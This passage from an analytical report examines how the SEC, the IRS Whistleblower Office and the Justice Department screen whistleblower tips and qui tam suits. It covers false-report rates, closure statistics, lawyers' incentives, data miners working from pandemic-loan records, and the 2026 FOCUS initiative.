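One law firm that represents whistleblowers puts the rate of false reporting at 0.0027 percent, based on the number of people the SEC has barred. At that rate, fewer than one of the 27,000 tips in fiscal 2025 would have been false. But the figure measures how often the SEC punishes frivolous award claims, not how often tips are baseless. It would also rise if the SEC became stricter, which may have happened in 2025, when the agency barred five people.

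Treating every unpaid tip as noise would give the opposite result, that more than 99 percent of tips are worthless. Neither number comes from checking whether the tips were true. To find out, the SEC would have to assign experienced staff to investigate a random sample of closed tips properly and then publish the results. The sample could exclude the two prolific senders or count them separately. It would also give an estimate of how many valid tips the SEC missed, which the present figures cannot.

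### What else agencies find difficult

GAO interviewed officials at the SEC, the tax service, the FTC and the Occupational Safety and Health Administration, which handles complaints of retaliation against workers. The two agencies that pay rewards, the SEC and the tax service, both complained about the volume of tips. The SEC mentioned the 14,000 tips it received from two people in 2024. The tax service's whistleblower office had received hundreds of purely speculative claims in 2023 and said their burden far outweighed their value.

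Critics of rewards would predict these complaints, and the officials making them have no obvious reason to disparage their own schemes. But the complaints don't show how many hours staff spent on bad submissions or whether anyone missed a serious case as a result. An agency might also have other reasons to stress its workload to Congress, such as wanting more staff.

All four agencies, including the two that pay nothing, said they struggled to get people to cooperate after they had made a report. A person who becomes a witness may lose their anonymity. Some potential informants told the FTC that a non-disclosure agreement stopped them from talking, and others would talk only after notifying the company under investigation, which gave the company time to prepare its answers. The SEC treats agreements that obstruct reporting as violations in themselves. By November 2024 it had brought 32 cases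 over attempts to impede whistleblowers, one of which ended in an $18 million penalty.

This matters for triage because a first reader often needs to ask a question. A tip from an engineer who can explain which document to request is much easier to judge than the same tip from someone who has stopped answering. The prospect of an award may help by giving informants a reason to stay in touch. In fiscal 2025 the SEC gave about $12 million to a group of whistleblowers who met its investigators many times and helped them widen the case. Its rules allow larger awards for this kind of help.

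By the end of fiscal 2024, the SEC had awarded whistleblowers more than $2.2 billion. Awards must be between 10 and 30 percent of the money collected, so GAO estimates that whistleblowers' information had contributed to collections of between $7.3 billion and $22 billion. The SEC keeps the exact total private so that nobody can work out which cases began with a whistleblower.

### Private lawyers as a filter

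Alexander Platt, a law professor at the University of Kansas, argues in *The Whistleblower Industrial Complex* (2023) that the SEC and the CFTC receive more tips than they can examine properly and in effect leave triage to private lawyers. Award data he obtained from the agencies under freedom of information law show awards concentrated among the clients of lawyers who bring many cases, including lawyers who used to work at the agencies.

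The SEC says its staff review every tip. This does not contradict Platt, because staff can look at all 27,000 and still give most of their attention to those from law firms they know. The North American officials Lockhart interviewed described the same preference.

There is a good case for letting lawyers screen tips. Besides turning away clients whose tips are unlikely to earn an award, lawyers can ask for missing dates and documents, remove what is irrelevant and explain why the conduct breaks a particular rule. They also have a reputation to protect, unlike someone who writes to the SEC once in a lifetime, because the agency will read a firm's next tip less eagerly if the firm has sent it worthless ones. The government pays nothing for the screening, since the lawyer's fee comes out of the client's award.

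Platt's data don't show how much of the lawyers' success comes from good screening. Experienced firms may win because they choose the strongest cases, because they improve them or because the agency reads their tips first. Whistleblowers with strong evidence may also seek out the best-known firms. Each of these would produce the same concentration of awards. To tell them apart, researchers would have to compare tips of similar strength from different kinds of sender, but the agencies keep tips confidential.

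Lawyers select cases for profit, which overlaps only partly with truth or public importance. Suppose a case takes $100,000 worth of a lawyer's time, the whistleblower's award is 20 percent of the sanction, and the lawyer's fee is 35 percent of the award. If the case could bring a $20 million sanction against a bank, the award would be $4 million and the lawyer's share $1.4 million, so the lawyer should take it if the chance of payment is better than about 7 percent. For a case that could bring a $1.5 million sanction against a small-town investment adviser, the fee would be $105,000, and the lawyer should refuse unless success is about 95 percent certain.

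People with sound information about small frauds therefore lose out, as does anyone who doesn't know that specialist lawyers exist or how to reach one. If they write to the SEC themselves, their tips compete for attention with all the other unsorted tips, including thousands from the two prolific senders. Insiders who want to remain anonymous are worse off, because the SEC requires them to file through a lawyer to be eligible for an award.

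Lawyers also have reason to avoid cases in which the money is gone. The SEC describes a whistleblower who explained complicated transactions, identified key witnesses and documents, and saved investigators significant time. The Commission granted an award in September 2025 but had nothing to pay because it had collected nothing from the defendants. An agency would want more tips like that one, but a lawyer working for a share of the award would have earned nothing.

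## The US tax service: why most whistleblower claims are turned down

The SEC publishes little about why its tips produce no result, but the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax authority, publishes a table of its reasons for closing whistleblower claims. In the fiscal year ending September 2024, it closed 13,221 claims and paid 700 of them, or 5 percent, according to the IRS Whistleblower Office's *Fiscal Year 2024 Annual Report* (2025). Not all of the unpaid claims were frivolous. For every claim it paid, the IRS turned down about three that it considered valid, because they involved too little tax or came too close to the legal deadline for assessing it.

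### One form and two award tracks

Unlike the SEC, the IRS has whistleblowers submit their tip and award claim together, on Form 211, so nearly everyone in these figures has asked for money. Most people who give the IRS information don't seek an award and can use a different form.

By law, the IRS must pay a whistleblower whose information contributes substantially to a case with more than $2 million in dispute, including tax, penalties and interest. If the accused is an individual, their income must also have exceeded $200,000 in at least one of the years concerned. The award is normally 15 to 30 percent of what the IRS collects, but it can be lower if the whistleblower relied mainly on public sources or planned the evasion. In smaller cases, the IRS may pay but doesn't have to.

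The threshold applies to the sum in dispute, so a claimant is still entitled to an award even if the taxpayer pays much less. If a $3 million dispute ends with the taxpayer paying $1 million, the whistleblower would normally receive between $150,000 and $300,000. In 2024, a federal budget rule reduced every award by 5.7 percent.

The threshold doesn't keep small claims out. Between fiscal 2018 and 2021, 88 percent of claims were on the discretionary track, according to *Additional Actions Are Needed to Improve Data Collection and Analysis* (2023), an audit by the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA), which oversees the IRS. These claims produce many awards but little money. In 2024, 84 discretionary awards totaled $3 million, while 21 mandatory awards totaled $120 million.

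Claimants must sign Form 211 under penalty of perjury. In 2024 the IRS rejected only 91 claims because they were unsigned or incomplete, so hardly anyone who files refuses to sign. The requirement may deter some liars from filing at all, but the figures don't include them. The IRS also received 152 anonymous claims, which it passed to the staff who handle ordinary reports.

The office counts each taxpayer a whistleblower names as a separate claim, so someone who reports a partnership and its nine partners makes one submission but creates ten claims. In 2024, the office turned 5,660 submissions into 14,926 claims. It paid 105 awards that year, covering 700 claims. That is fewer than 2 awards for every 100 submissions received in 2024, although the awards went to people who had filed long before.

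About 4,500 people filed claims in 2024, averaging roughly 1.25 submissions each. Nobody dominates the submissions the way two people dominate the SEC's tips. But the office may count a package of 300 forms about 300 companies as one submission, so one person could still have filed a large share of the claims.

### Why claims fail

| Outcome in fiscal 2024 | Claims closed | Share | Was the allegation sound? |
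|---|---|---|---|
| No actionable issue | 9,651 | 73% | Unknown |
| Too small to pursue | 1,451 | 11% | The IRS thought so |
| Paid | 700 | 5% | Yes |
| Too little time left to assess the tax | 613 | 5% | The IRS thought so |
| Referred for action, but the field office took none | 230 | 2% | Unknown |
| Anonymous | 152 | 1% | Unknown |
| Audit led to no change on the issue reported | 128 | under 1% | Not confirmed |
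| Unsigned or incomplete | 91 | under 1% | Unknown |
| Audit confirmed the issue, but the IRS collected nothing | 44 | under 1% | Yes |
| Other reasons | 161 | 1% | Mixed |

The IRS closed 2,064 claims (16 percent) as too small or too late, though it describes them as containing "valid and legitimate issues". No auditor tested these claims, so some would probably have failed under audit, but it would be wrong to call them frivolous. Some of the late ones may have been on time when they arrived, because the IRS checks the deadline when a reviewer reaches the claim.

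Whistleblowers can't easily tell whether a case is big enough for the IRS to pursue. Each division of the IRS sets its own minimum, and TIGTA blacked out the amounts in the published version of its audit. Secrecy presumably stops taxpayers from cheating by just less than the minimum, but it also means people will keep sending true reports about cases that are too small for the IRS to use.

The 9,651 claims with "no actionable issue" are much harder to interpret. The IRS says only that the division responsible decided it could not act on the information. The second most common kind of allegation in 2024 was a general accusation of fraud. The "no actionable issue" group probably mixes true but vague reports with mistaken and malicious ones, and the published figures don't separate them.

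The 128 claims in the "no change" row are the only ones that an audit clearly failed to support. If every claim with no actionable issue was also baseless, 74 percent of claims would be noise. The true share could be almost anywhere between 1 and 74 percent, and frivolous claims make up an unknown part of it.

The evidence is better for claims that auditors pursued. For fiscal 2018 to mid-2022, the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration measured how often audits linked to whistleblower claims ended with no extra tax. In general audits of individuals and smaller businesses, 10 to 13 percent of whistleblower cases ended this way each year, compared with 9 to 11 percent of all such audits. Among large businesses, the range was 7 to 31 percent for whistleblower cases and 19 to 24 percent overall. Whistleblower cases that pass screening therefore seem to waste auditors' time about as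 often as other cases do.

But an audit that brings in tax doesn't necessarily prove the whistleblower right. In some audits that began with a whistleblower's claim, TIGTA found that the claim had contributed nothing to the extra tax raised. In fiscal 2019, large-business audits with whistleblower claims attached ended in net refunds of almost $2.6 billion to the companies. The IRS suggested that a tax relief law might explain the refunds in 2019 and 2020, but the law passed in March 2020, after fiscal 2019 had ended. TIGTA could not tell whether the claims had prompted the audits.

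When auditors finish, they record on a form how a whistleblower's information helped. But the Whistleblower Office left many of the answers in individual documents and never calculated how often audits confirmed the claims. The IRS agreed in 2023 to begin tracking this, though the 2024 report still doesn't include the rate.

### From Form 211 to an award

Intake staff check whether a submission is complete and whether it belongs with an earlier one, then assign a claim number for each taxpayer it names. In 2024 this took 14 days on average. Reviewers then send the claim to the right part of the IRS, where staff decide whether it merits action. Claims about businesses with more than $10 million in assets go to one division, claims about charities and pension plans to another, and allegations about illegal income to criminal investigators.

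Most claims end at this point. Of the claims it received between fiscal 2018 and 2021, the IRS referred 9 percent for possible action. The rate was 22 percent on the mandatory track, which handles claims about large sums, and 7 percent on the discretionary track. Criminal investigators had the highest referral rate, at 55 percent. In 2024 the Whistleblower Office set up its own team to pick out credible claims that match the agency's priorities and reject those with nothing to act on.

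A specialist then reviews every claim that might qualify for a mandatory award, and some of the others. The specialist can interview the whistleblower, which may reveal facts the person hadn't thought important. The specialist also removes material the IRS cannot lawfully use. If the whistleblower took privileged legal documents, for example, the specialist can keep them from the auditor so that they don't compromise the case.

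An audit generally lasts one to three years, after which the taxpayer can appeal or go to court. The IRS usually has ten years to collect the tax. It generally pays the whistleblower only after the taxpayer has paid and the period for claiming a refund has run out, which often takes another two years. TIGTA put the average wait at nine years for discretionary awards and eleven for mandatory ones. At a discount rate of 10 percent a year, $1 million paid in eleven years is worth about $350,000 today.

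Sorting claims accounts for little of this delay. For the mandatory awards paid in 2024, the Whistleblower Office's own work, including calculating the awards, took an average of 1.09 years. The office has also begun paying for parts of a case as they finish, and $109.4 million of that year's $123.5 million in awards was paid this way.

The backlog is also mostly beyond the first screen. At the end of fiscal 2024, the IRS had 31,852 open claims:

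| Stage | Open claims | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Intake and first screening | 1,987 | 6% |
| With specialists, auditors or investigators | 6,017 | 19% |
| Waiting for action on a related claim to finish | 13,034 | 41% |
| Taxpayer appeals and lawsuits | 625 | 2% |
| Waiting for the taxpayer to pay | 4,159 | 13% |
| Award decisions, including refusals | 5,891 | 18% |
| Lawsuits by whistleblowers | 139 | under 1% |

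The 1,987 claims at the first stage equal about seven weeks of new claims. That roughly matches the 14 days for intake plus the agency's targets of 25 days for screening and seven for sending a refusal, so claims were not piling up unread. The total number of open claims still grew by 1,717 over the year, because new claims outnumbered closures.

A short queue doesn't show that reviewers made the right decisions, because wrongly closing a sound claim also shortens the queue. The financial loss from such a mistake can be enormous. The IRS recently paid a record $310 million to three people who helped expose one wealthy person's offshore tax shelters (Rainey, 2026, *IRS Paid Record Whistleblower Award of $310 Million*). Awards are capped at 30 percent of the money collected, so the agency must have collected more than $1 billion, over twice the sum behind all its awards in 2024.

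After the award, the government keeps about $700 million. If a second reading of a rejected claim costs $590, the average processing cost that Nyreröd and Spagnolo estimated, second readings would pay for themselves by rescuing one such case in every 1.2 million claims reread. This leaves out the cost of the investigation and the chance that the IRS would have found the money anyway.

### Repeat filers and the duty to answer

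The Whistleblower Office complains about people who keep filing after it has told them it can't pursue their information. Others build claims entirely from public records, and some have sent hundreds. The office made a similar complaint to GAO.

Besides reading these claims, the office tries to answer every one, however weak, and it must keep records and defend its refusals if the claimant sues. It says the Tax Court's review of any letter that disposes of a claim adds to the cost. Government lawyers have to deal with claimants' arguments even when they win, as in August 2026, when the court refused to let a man who had been denied an award add documents to the official record, according to Law360's *Tax Court Won't Add Docs In Whistleblower Award Row*.

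Having to answer every claim can take far more time than reading them. Suppose, using invented numbers, that one person files 300 claims and each takes ten minutes to read, or 50 hours in all. If each refusal needs half an hour of letters and record-keeping, refusing them all adds 150 hours. If the person then contests three refusals in court, at 100 hours each, the total reaches 500 hours, ten times as long as the reading alone.

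Baseless claims can also harm the people they accuse. In 2022 the Tax Court ruled that in certain appeals a whistleblower may see much more of the accused taxpayer's confidential file than the IRS used to disclose. The taxpayer isn't a party to the case and typically doesn't know about it. The tax code doesn't prohibit the whistleblower from sharing the information, although the court will often forbid its use outside the case.

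The IRS has to answer so many people partly because whistleblowers use the same form, Form 211, to submit a tip and request money. The agency must decide on the request even when it does nothing with the information, whereas most tips to the SEC never require such a decision.

There are still good reasons to answer whistleblowers. A person who hears nothing for a decade may stop cooperating, and an appeal lets someone with a sound claim challenge a bad refusal. Whistleblowers had complained for years that the IRS told them nothing, and in 2019 Congress required it to notify them when it refers a claim for audit and when the taxpayer pays. The office sent 5,646 of these notices in 2024. Claimants can also ask about the progress of their case.

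The office wants to deal with duplicate and meritless claims more summarily. It is also considering clearer explanations of its refusals, according to The Tax Adviser's *IRS releases Whistleblower Office operating plan*. Clearer explanations might stop an honest person from resubmitting an unusable claim, but they could also give a determined repeat filer more to dispute.

### An easier form and fewer staff

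In December 2025 the IRS began accepting Form 211 from a phone or laptop, as well as on paper (IRS, *Whistleblower Office announces new digital Form 211*, 2025). Seven months later, the IRS (2026) said that "submission rates have reached unprecedented levels" as a result.

The legal range for awards had not changed, so more people seem to have filed because filing had become easier. The form may not be the only reason, since the IRS had also opened a central web page for tips and begun to publicise particular tax schemes. In its statement, the IRS did not give the number of submissions or indicate their quality. An easier form helps people with evidence as well as people with only a hunch, and nothing published so far shows which group grew more.

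The latest detailed figures predate the form. The Whistleblower Office doesn't appear to have published a report for fiscal 2025, and its reports often come out eight months or more after the year ends. Weak evidence suggests that the quality of claims wasn't declining before the change. The office sent 1,942 notices of referral for audit in 2024, up from 1,038 in 2021, while the number of new claims rose only slightly. But TIGTA had found that the office failed to send the required notice in 46 of 147 sampled cases, and fixing that problem alone could explain about half the increase.

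The reasons for closure in fiscal 2026 should provide the first real clue to whether the digital form has brought in more poor claims. The IRS usually rejects an unactionable claim within weeks, so an increase would appear in the closure data long before it affected awards. But a higher rejection rate could also mean that reviewers had become stricter.

The agency is now trying to influence what people send by issuing "Whistleblower Alerts", which name areas of suspected abuse in the hope of reaching people with direct knowledge (IRS, 2026). Cohn (2026) reports in *IRS gives tax-exempt groups closer scrutiny* that officials also want whistleblowers' help in policing these groups. Claims about tax-exempt groups produced only 16 awards, worth about $430,000 in total, between October 2017 and June 2021. But audits of charities often concern how they operate rather than how much tax they owe,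 so awards are a poor measure of what those claims achieve.

The Whistleblower Office grew from 49 employees to 84 in 2024, partly because it took over the intake team from another division. The IRS as a whole has since shrunk, from 99,628 employees in 2024 to 80,967 in 2025, according to CPA Practice Advisor's *IRS Provides Year in Review in 2025 Data Book*. Audits brought in $3.5 billion less in fiscal 2025 as the agency lost thousands of auditors and other staff, according to CBS News' *IRS audit revenue plunged following mass layoffs, Treasury watchdog finds*.

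The criminal investigators have also lost staff and moved resources away from tax crimes, a shift that TIGTA's *Annual Program Plan* (2025) lists for review. Their cases accounted for 54 percent of all award money between October 2017 and June 2021. As at the SEC, having fewer investigators may leave more sound claims unused.

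## The False Claims Act: lawsuits by insiders and by data miners

Someone whose claim the IRS rejects can contest the refusal in court but cannot take over the case against the taxpayer. By contrast, a relator under the False Claims Act sues the accused firm in the government's name and can usually continue alone if the Justice Department decides not to take part. Relators filed 712 such suits in fiscal 2023 and nearly 1,300 in fiscal 2025, while the law's rewards stayed the same. Most of the growth came from data miners, relators who work from public datasets.

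### From a sealed complaint to a trial

A relator files the complaint in federal court under seal, hidden from the public and the defendant, and gives the Justice Department a written account of the evidence. The seal lasts at least 60 days, and the department routinely gets extensions, according to Greenberg Traurig's *DOJ Issues Guidance to Expedite FCA Investigations Involving Benefits Fraud* (2026). During that time the department is legally required to investigate, unlike the SEC when it receives a tip.

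The department can then join the suit, decline to join, or ask the court to dismiss it over the relator's objection. If the department joins, it takes over the main responsibility for the case and the relator normally gets 15 to 25 percent of the money recovered. If it declines, the relator can go on alone for 25 to 30 percent. A firm that loses owes three times what the fraud cost the government, plus penalties, so a relator who won alone on a $10 million fraud would receive at least $7.5 million.

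A recent appeal shows how long these cases can last. Brook Jackson worked for about two weeks in 2020 at Ventavia, a company that ran three of the test sites for Pfizer's COVID-19 vaccine. She reported to the Food and Drug Administration that the sites were breaking the rules, and Ventavia fired her the same day. She sued in January 2021. The Justice Department declined to join, so she went on alone. Only after she had lost and got permission to amend her complaint did the department step in to end the case, arguing that her claims lacked merit, conflicted with public health policy and would burden three government bodies with requests for documents. In *United States ex rel. Jackson v. Ventavia Research Group* (Willett, 2026), the Fifth Circuit court of appeals upheld the dismissal in November 2026, almost six years after she sued.

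Mistakes in triage have different consequences under the False Claims Act than at the SEC. When the SEC closes a sound tip, the sender can do little about it, but a relator whose sound case the department turns down can still try to prove it. Baseless claims do more harm to the accused under the Act, though. The SEC can close a baseless tip without the firm ever hearing of it, while a baseless suit becomes public when the seal lifts, and the firm then has to pay lawyers to get rid of it unless the relator or the department drops it first.

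### The obstacles to a weak suit

Courts generally don't let relators represent themselves, because the claim belongs to the government, so a relator has to find a lawyer. That lawyer usually works for a share of the award and has the same reasons to be selective about cases as the lawyers who bring tips to the SEC. Casey and Niblett argue that private litigation helps the government screen claims in this way, since suing costs far more than filling in a form.

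Adding the cost of a lawsuit to their example of the two employees shows how. At a reward of 25 percent, the employee with only a rumour expected $500,000 from a tip and stood to lose $250,000. If a lawsuit costs another $400,000, that employee stands to lose $650,000 and stays quiet, while the one with the damning document still expects a large net gain. If a lawyer pays the $400,000 in return for 35 percent of the award, the lawyer can expect only $175,000 from the rumour and turns the case down.

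The argument has a gap, however, because $400,000 is the cost of fighting a case to the end. A relator can instead file, wait to see whether the government joins, and drop the suit if it doesn't. This costs much less, especially for someone who can reuse the same research in a hundred complaints. The cost of a lawsuit can also deter sound claims about small frauds, since lawyers have the same reason to refuse them here as at the SEC.

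The complaint also has to satisfy Rule 9(b) of the federal court rules, which requires anyone alleging fraud to set out the circumstances "with particularity". In practice, the whistleblower must state who did what, when, and how it misled the government. A nurse's report that her hospital overbills, with no dates or patients, would be a poor tip if she sent it to the SEC or the IRS, but if she filed it as a lawsuit it would probably fail at the first hearing. The rule can also defeat honest insiders who saw the scheme but not the bills, which another department kept.

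Under the public disclosure bar, a court must normally dismiss a suit if substantially the same allegations have already appeared in the news media or in certain government reports and hearings, unless the relator has independent knowledge that adds something material. The Justice Department can also keep such a suit alive by opposing dismissal (WilmerHale, *DOJ Announces Initiative for Data Miners Filing Qui Tam Complaints*, 2026). In 2011 the Supreme Court held that an agency's written answer to a freedom of information request counts as a government report, so a relator who builds a case from official records risks dismissal. But a table of loans does not itself allege fraud, and it is debatable when publishing such data amounts to disclosing the allegation.

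The first-to-file bar blocks a second relator from suing over the same facts while the first suit is pending. It spares the department from paying twice for one discovery. It also gives people a reason to file quickly rather than take time to check their claims, especially when several are searching the same public dataset.

A court can order a relator to pay the defendant's legal fees if the government did not take the case and the claim was clearly frivolous, clearly vexatious or meant mainly to harass. Courts rarely do so, according to the law firm Eimer Stahl. The penalty *s* in the filing formula is therefore small for nearly everyone.

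### How often the government ends a suit

The department's power to have a suit dismissed is the closest thing in this system to an agency closing a tip. In January 2018 Michael Granston, who ran the department's civil fraud section, wrote a memo telling its lawyers when to use this power. McDermott's *The New Justice Manual* describes seven grounds for dismissal, which the department later put into its manual for prosecutors. They include that a suit lacks merit, duplicates an existing government investigation, interferes with an agency's programmes or would cost the government more than it is likely to bring in. In a statement about the memo, published by Legal Newsline, the department called for dismissal "only where truly warranted".

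The Supreme Court strengthened the government's power to dismiss these suits in 2023. In *Polansky*, a case about hospital billing, it held that the government can join a suit it initially declined to join and have it dismissed, and that judges should refuse only in exceptional cases.

The department still rarely uses its power to dismiss these suits. It did so about six times a year under the Biden administration and 25 times in 2025, according to a speech by the deputy assistant attorney general Brenna Jenny, described in Morgan Lewis' *Commercial Litigation Branch Head Outlines DOJ Enforcement Priorities, Reinforces (c)(2)(a) Dismissal Authority* (2026). The 25 dismissals equal about 2 percent of the suits filed in fiscal 2025, and six would be under 1 percent of the 712 suits filed in fiscal 2023. These comparisons are rough because many of the dismissed suits were filed in earlier years.

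The count would be a poor measure of frivolous suits in any case. It leaves out relators who withdraw when the department threatens to have their suits dismissed, as the law firm Wiley noted in 2021 in *DOJ Rescinds Agency Guidance Policy Expanding the FCA Landscape*. Jenny said the department also presses relators with meritless suits to drop them. The count also leaves out suits that judges dismiss at the defendant's request. But it includes some suits that may have had merit, because the department ended them for reasons of policy or cost.

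Senator Chuck Grassley, who wrote the 1986 amendments that revived the law, worries about this last group. In a letter to the department, Grassley (2026) pointed out that an agency might withhold its support from a suit because the fraud embarrassed it. The department had told him of ten cases since January 2020, or about two a year, in which it sought dismissal after declining to join. Even a small number could matter if insiders hear of them. Dismissing suits for reasons unrelated to their strength lowers the expected reward for everyone, not just for people with weak evidence. Insiders with careers at stake have the most to lose from spending years on a case that the government then ends.

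Dismissals will probably become more common. The department revised its manual on 18 September 2026 to tell lawyers to consider dismissal whenever they decline a suit and to keep reconsidering it afterwards, according to Bureaucracy Times' *DOJ Rewrites the Rules on Whistleblower Suits* (2026). Paul Perkins, who helped oversee the revision before joining a law firm's white-collar defence group, expects the department to use the power "more aggressively". He told Bloomberg, in a report carried by Claims Journal as *Ex-DOJ Official Sees More False Claims Act Cases Getting Tossed* (2026), that defendants can now ask for dismissal too. Other False Claims Act lawyers disagree about how much will change in practice, according to Law360's *FCA Bar Debates Impact Of Updated Justice Manual*.

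The courts could still end qui tam suits. Morrison Foerster's *True Facts About False Claims* (2026) reports that the Eleventh Circuit rejected one constitutional objection to them on 1 September 2026 but sent two others back to the trial court. It also reports that a similar challenge was pending in the Third Circuit in October and that three Supreme Court Justices have expressed doubts.

### Where the new suits come from

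| Fiscal year | Qui tam suits filed | Change on the year before |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 712 | |
| 2024 | 980 | up 38% |
| 2025 | 1,297 | up 32% |
| 2026, to 30 April | over 780 | |

The department gave the last of these figures in its *FOCUS Initiative for Data Miners Filing Qui Tam Complaints* (2026). It said the year was on pace for another record, but 780 suits in seven months works out at about 1,340 for the whole year, only slightly more than in 2025. The pace may have been rising. Jenny had put the figure at 480 in February, according to the Federal Bar Association (2026), so about 300 more suits arrived in the roughly ten weeks before the end of April. The fiscal year closed on 30 September, and the 2026 total should follow early in 2027, since the department published the 2025 total in January 2026.

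According to the same paper, data miners have filed more than 45 percent of all suits since the start of fiscal 2024. Relators filed roughly 3,060 suits in those 31 months, so at least 1,375 came from data miners and at most about 1,680 from insiders and other traditional relators. That group therefore filed no more than 650 a year, fewer than the 712 suits filed in 2023, some of which may also have come from data miners. On these figures, data miners account for the entire rise in suits, much as two people account for the SEC's increase.

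Within the total, some kinds of suit rose and others fell. Jenny reported more suits over customs fraud, and more from IT and security staff who said their employers had ignored warnings. But overall there is no sign that rewards have suddenly begun to tempt more employees to sue. Instead, it has become easier to find something to sue about. Perkins attributes part of the growth to relators who use AI and data analytics to look for "fraud signals". Law360's *With Data And AI, Whistleblowers Set Off An FCA Tidal Wave* reports that experts think this exposes more companies to potentially false allegations.

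### From a loan record to a complaint

Data miners have been especially active with pandemic loans. Under the Paycheck Protection Program, the government guaranteed loans to small businesses and forgave them if the borrower spent the money on wages and a few other costs. The Small Business Administration later published each borrower's name, loan amount and reported number of jobs.

The limit for most borrowers was two and a half times the average monthly payroll, counting no more than $100,000 a year in pay for each employee. That allows at most $20,833 per employee. A data miner can divide every loan in the published file by the number of jobs and list those above the limit. Suppose a dental practice borrowed $300,000 and reported ten jobs. That is $30,000 per job, so the practice appears to have borrowed about $92,000 too much. The miner adds the practice's entry in the state company register,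 looks for other loans at the same address, and drafts a complaint alleging that the owner inflated the payroll. The apparent loss, tripled, is $275,000. If the government joins the case and the miner's share is 20 percent, the miner gets $55,000.

But the practice may have done nothing wrong. Perhaps it employed 15 people in 2019, the year on which it based its payroll figure, and reported the ten who were left when it applied in April 2020. The loan would then be $20,000 per employee, which is within the limit. Employers could also add health insurance and pension contributions to the capped pay, which can push a legitimate loan above $20,833 per employee. Or someone at the bank may have typed the wrong number of jobs. Even if the owner borrowed too much, the owner is liable only if they knew the application was false or were reckless about it, and someone who misread hastily written rules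 might have been neither.

The payroll tax filings would settle most of this. The government has them and an insider may have seen them, but the data miner has not.

The rarity of fraud makes matters worse. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1 percent of a million loans are fraudulently large, and that the miner's test flags half of those and 2 percent of the honest ones. The test flags 5,000 fraudulent loans and 19,800 honest ones, so only about one flagged loan in five is fraudulent, even though the test is 25 times as likely to flag a fraudulent loan as an honest one. A careful miner would investigate further and discard most of the list, but the financial incentive to do so is modest. If drafting another complaint costs $5,000, a 10 percent chance of receiving $55,000 covers that cost on average.

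Courts have dismissed suits built this way. In 2020 the Fifth Circuit rejected one from a data firm that had found a Texas hospital group using certain lucrative Medicare billing codes more often than other hospitals. The figures were consistent with fraud, but also with the group having followed new official coding guidance sooner than others.

Outsiders who work from public material do best when it contains the misconduct itself, or something close to it, and when they have the expertise to recognise it. WilmerHale describes a molecular biologist who reads scientific papers online in search of errors, and whose suit led the Dana-Farber Cancer Institute to settle allegations of fraud over research grants. The biologist could examine the disputed papers, whereas a data miner working from a loan ratio can only suspect that some other document, which they cannot see, is false.

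### The FOCUS initiative

On 30 April 2026 the department announced FOCUS (Fraud Oversight through Careful Use of Statistics), which is meant to direct its attention to the good data miners, rather than asking for data miners to be shut out.

The guidance asks data miners to use signals that correlate well with fraud, to learn the rules of the programme they are studying and to consider innocent explanations before they sue. The complaint should explain why the data, together with other evidence, suggest that a statement was false and that the defendant knew it. For the dental practice, that would mean at least finding out how many people it employed in 2019.

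Data miners can also meet the department's civil fraud lawyers to present their methods. The Justice Department's *Civil Division Announces FOCUS Initiative for Data Miners Filing Qui Tam Complaints* quotes Jenny as saying that data miners should be ready to explain how they validate their findings and what sets their approach apart. They don't have to attend a meeting before suing, but the department will give priority to people who have shown that they do careful work. It expects the best data miners to use the most advanced AI models, and it welcomes newcomers whom AI agents have made capable of this work, as long as they are rigorous.

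The department is thus sorting the people who file lawsuits as well as the lawsuits themselves, as the SEC does when it reads tips from familiar law firms first. This makes sense for data miners because one method may generate hundreds of complaints, so an hour spent finding a flaw in the method can save hundreds of hours of review. The department could go further and test methods against records that only it can see. It could draw 100 loans at random from a miner's list, compare them with payroll tax filings, and learn within weeks whether the hit rate is closer to 20 percent or 80 percent. The announcement doesn't mention such a test or set any minimum accuracy.

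FOCUS carries no penalty for those who ignore it. Dorsey's *DOJ Launches FOCUS Initiative* (2026) interprets it as an attempt to discourage suits that would not survive a motion to dismiss, and WilmerHale thinks the department might itself seek to dismiss suits because the filers did not follow the guidance. At 25 dismissals a year, that would not have been much of a threat to people who together file several hundred suits a year.

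### Do data miners' suits fail more often?

The department supports its advice with the results of pandemic-loan cases. It counts about 840 settlements and judgments, worth more than $850 million. More than three-quarters came from cases the department started itself, which it takes as a sign that qui tam suits in this area may succeed less often.

The figures don't show that, because the department doesn't report how many qui tam suits were filed. The figures imply that at most about 210 of the outcomes came from such suits. That would be a 20 percent success rate if relators filed 1,050 pandemic-loan suits, but 70 percent if they filed 300. The department's own success rate is also unknown, and it is hard to define because the department can investigate a loan and drop the matter without filing a complaint, while a relator's mistaken suit stays in the court record.

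Many of the data miners' suits are also recent, and some must still be under seal. If 600 of the 1,050 suits in the first example were undecided, the success rate among the rest would be 47 percent. Some of the 210 successful suits may also have come from insiders. For instance, Law360's *Chinese Fiberglass Co. Pays $5M Over PPP Loan Fraud Claim* reports a $5.1 million settlement of a whistleblower's suit, about five times the average for these cases. It does not specify what kind of relator brought the suit.

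The department may well still be right. It can check a suspicious loan against tax and bank records before it accuses anyone, so its cases ought to succeed more often. To show that it is right, the department would have to publish how many of the pandemic-loan suits filed in, say, fiscal 2023 ended in a recovery, a dismissal or a withdrawal, with separate counts for insiders and data miners.

The paper also states that the government pursued about 22 percent of all qui tam suits in recent years and recovered money as a result. This figure is better because it is a share of all suits. It is also far above the 5 percent of closed claims that the IRS paid in 2024. Lawyers and pleading rules may explain part of that gap, although the two agencies count different things.

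The other 78 percent of suits are not necessarily baseless. The department may decline a suit because the sum is small or its lawyers are busy, and the relator may then win. The largest jury verdict in the law's history, $1.64 billion against the drug company Janssen, came in a suit that the government had declined to join. Janssen's appeal is the one pending in the Third Circuit. The 22 percent figure also combines suits by insiders and data miners, so it doesn't show whether the government pursues one group's suits more often. If data miners brought 45 percent of the suits, the government could have pursued none of theirs and 40 percent of everyone else's, or 22 percent of each.

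Such figures may become even harder to interpret, because the department has begun deliberately leaving some sound cases to relators. Shumate (2026), in *Accelerating Review and Enhancing Enforcement in Benefits Fraud Matters*, told the department's lawyers to sort new suits over state-run benefits, such as Medicaid and food assistance, within 60 days where possible and 120 at most. The lawyers are to investigate further, let the relator proceed, or seek dismissal if the allegations are too vague or legally deficient. Cases are suited to relators if they have some corroboration, a familiar kind of scheme and likely damages below $10 million. The department expects to keep most suits.

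In the example of the thousand tips, an agency with staff for only 135 investigations had to leave sound cases untouched. Under the False Claims Act, the department can leave some such cases to relators and their lawyers, who do the work at their own expense. The department still has to supervise them, and the firms they sue still have to defend themselves, so the arrangement depends on how well the department reads each case in the first 60 days.

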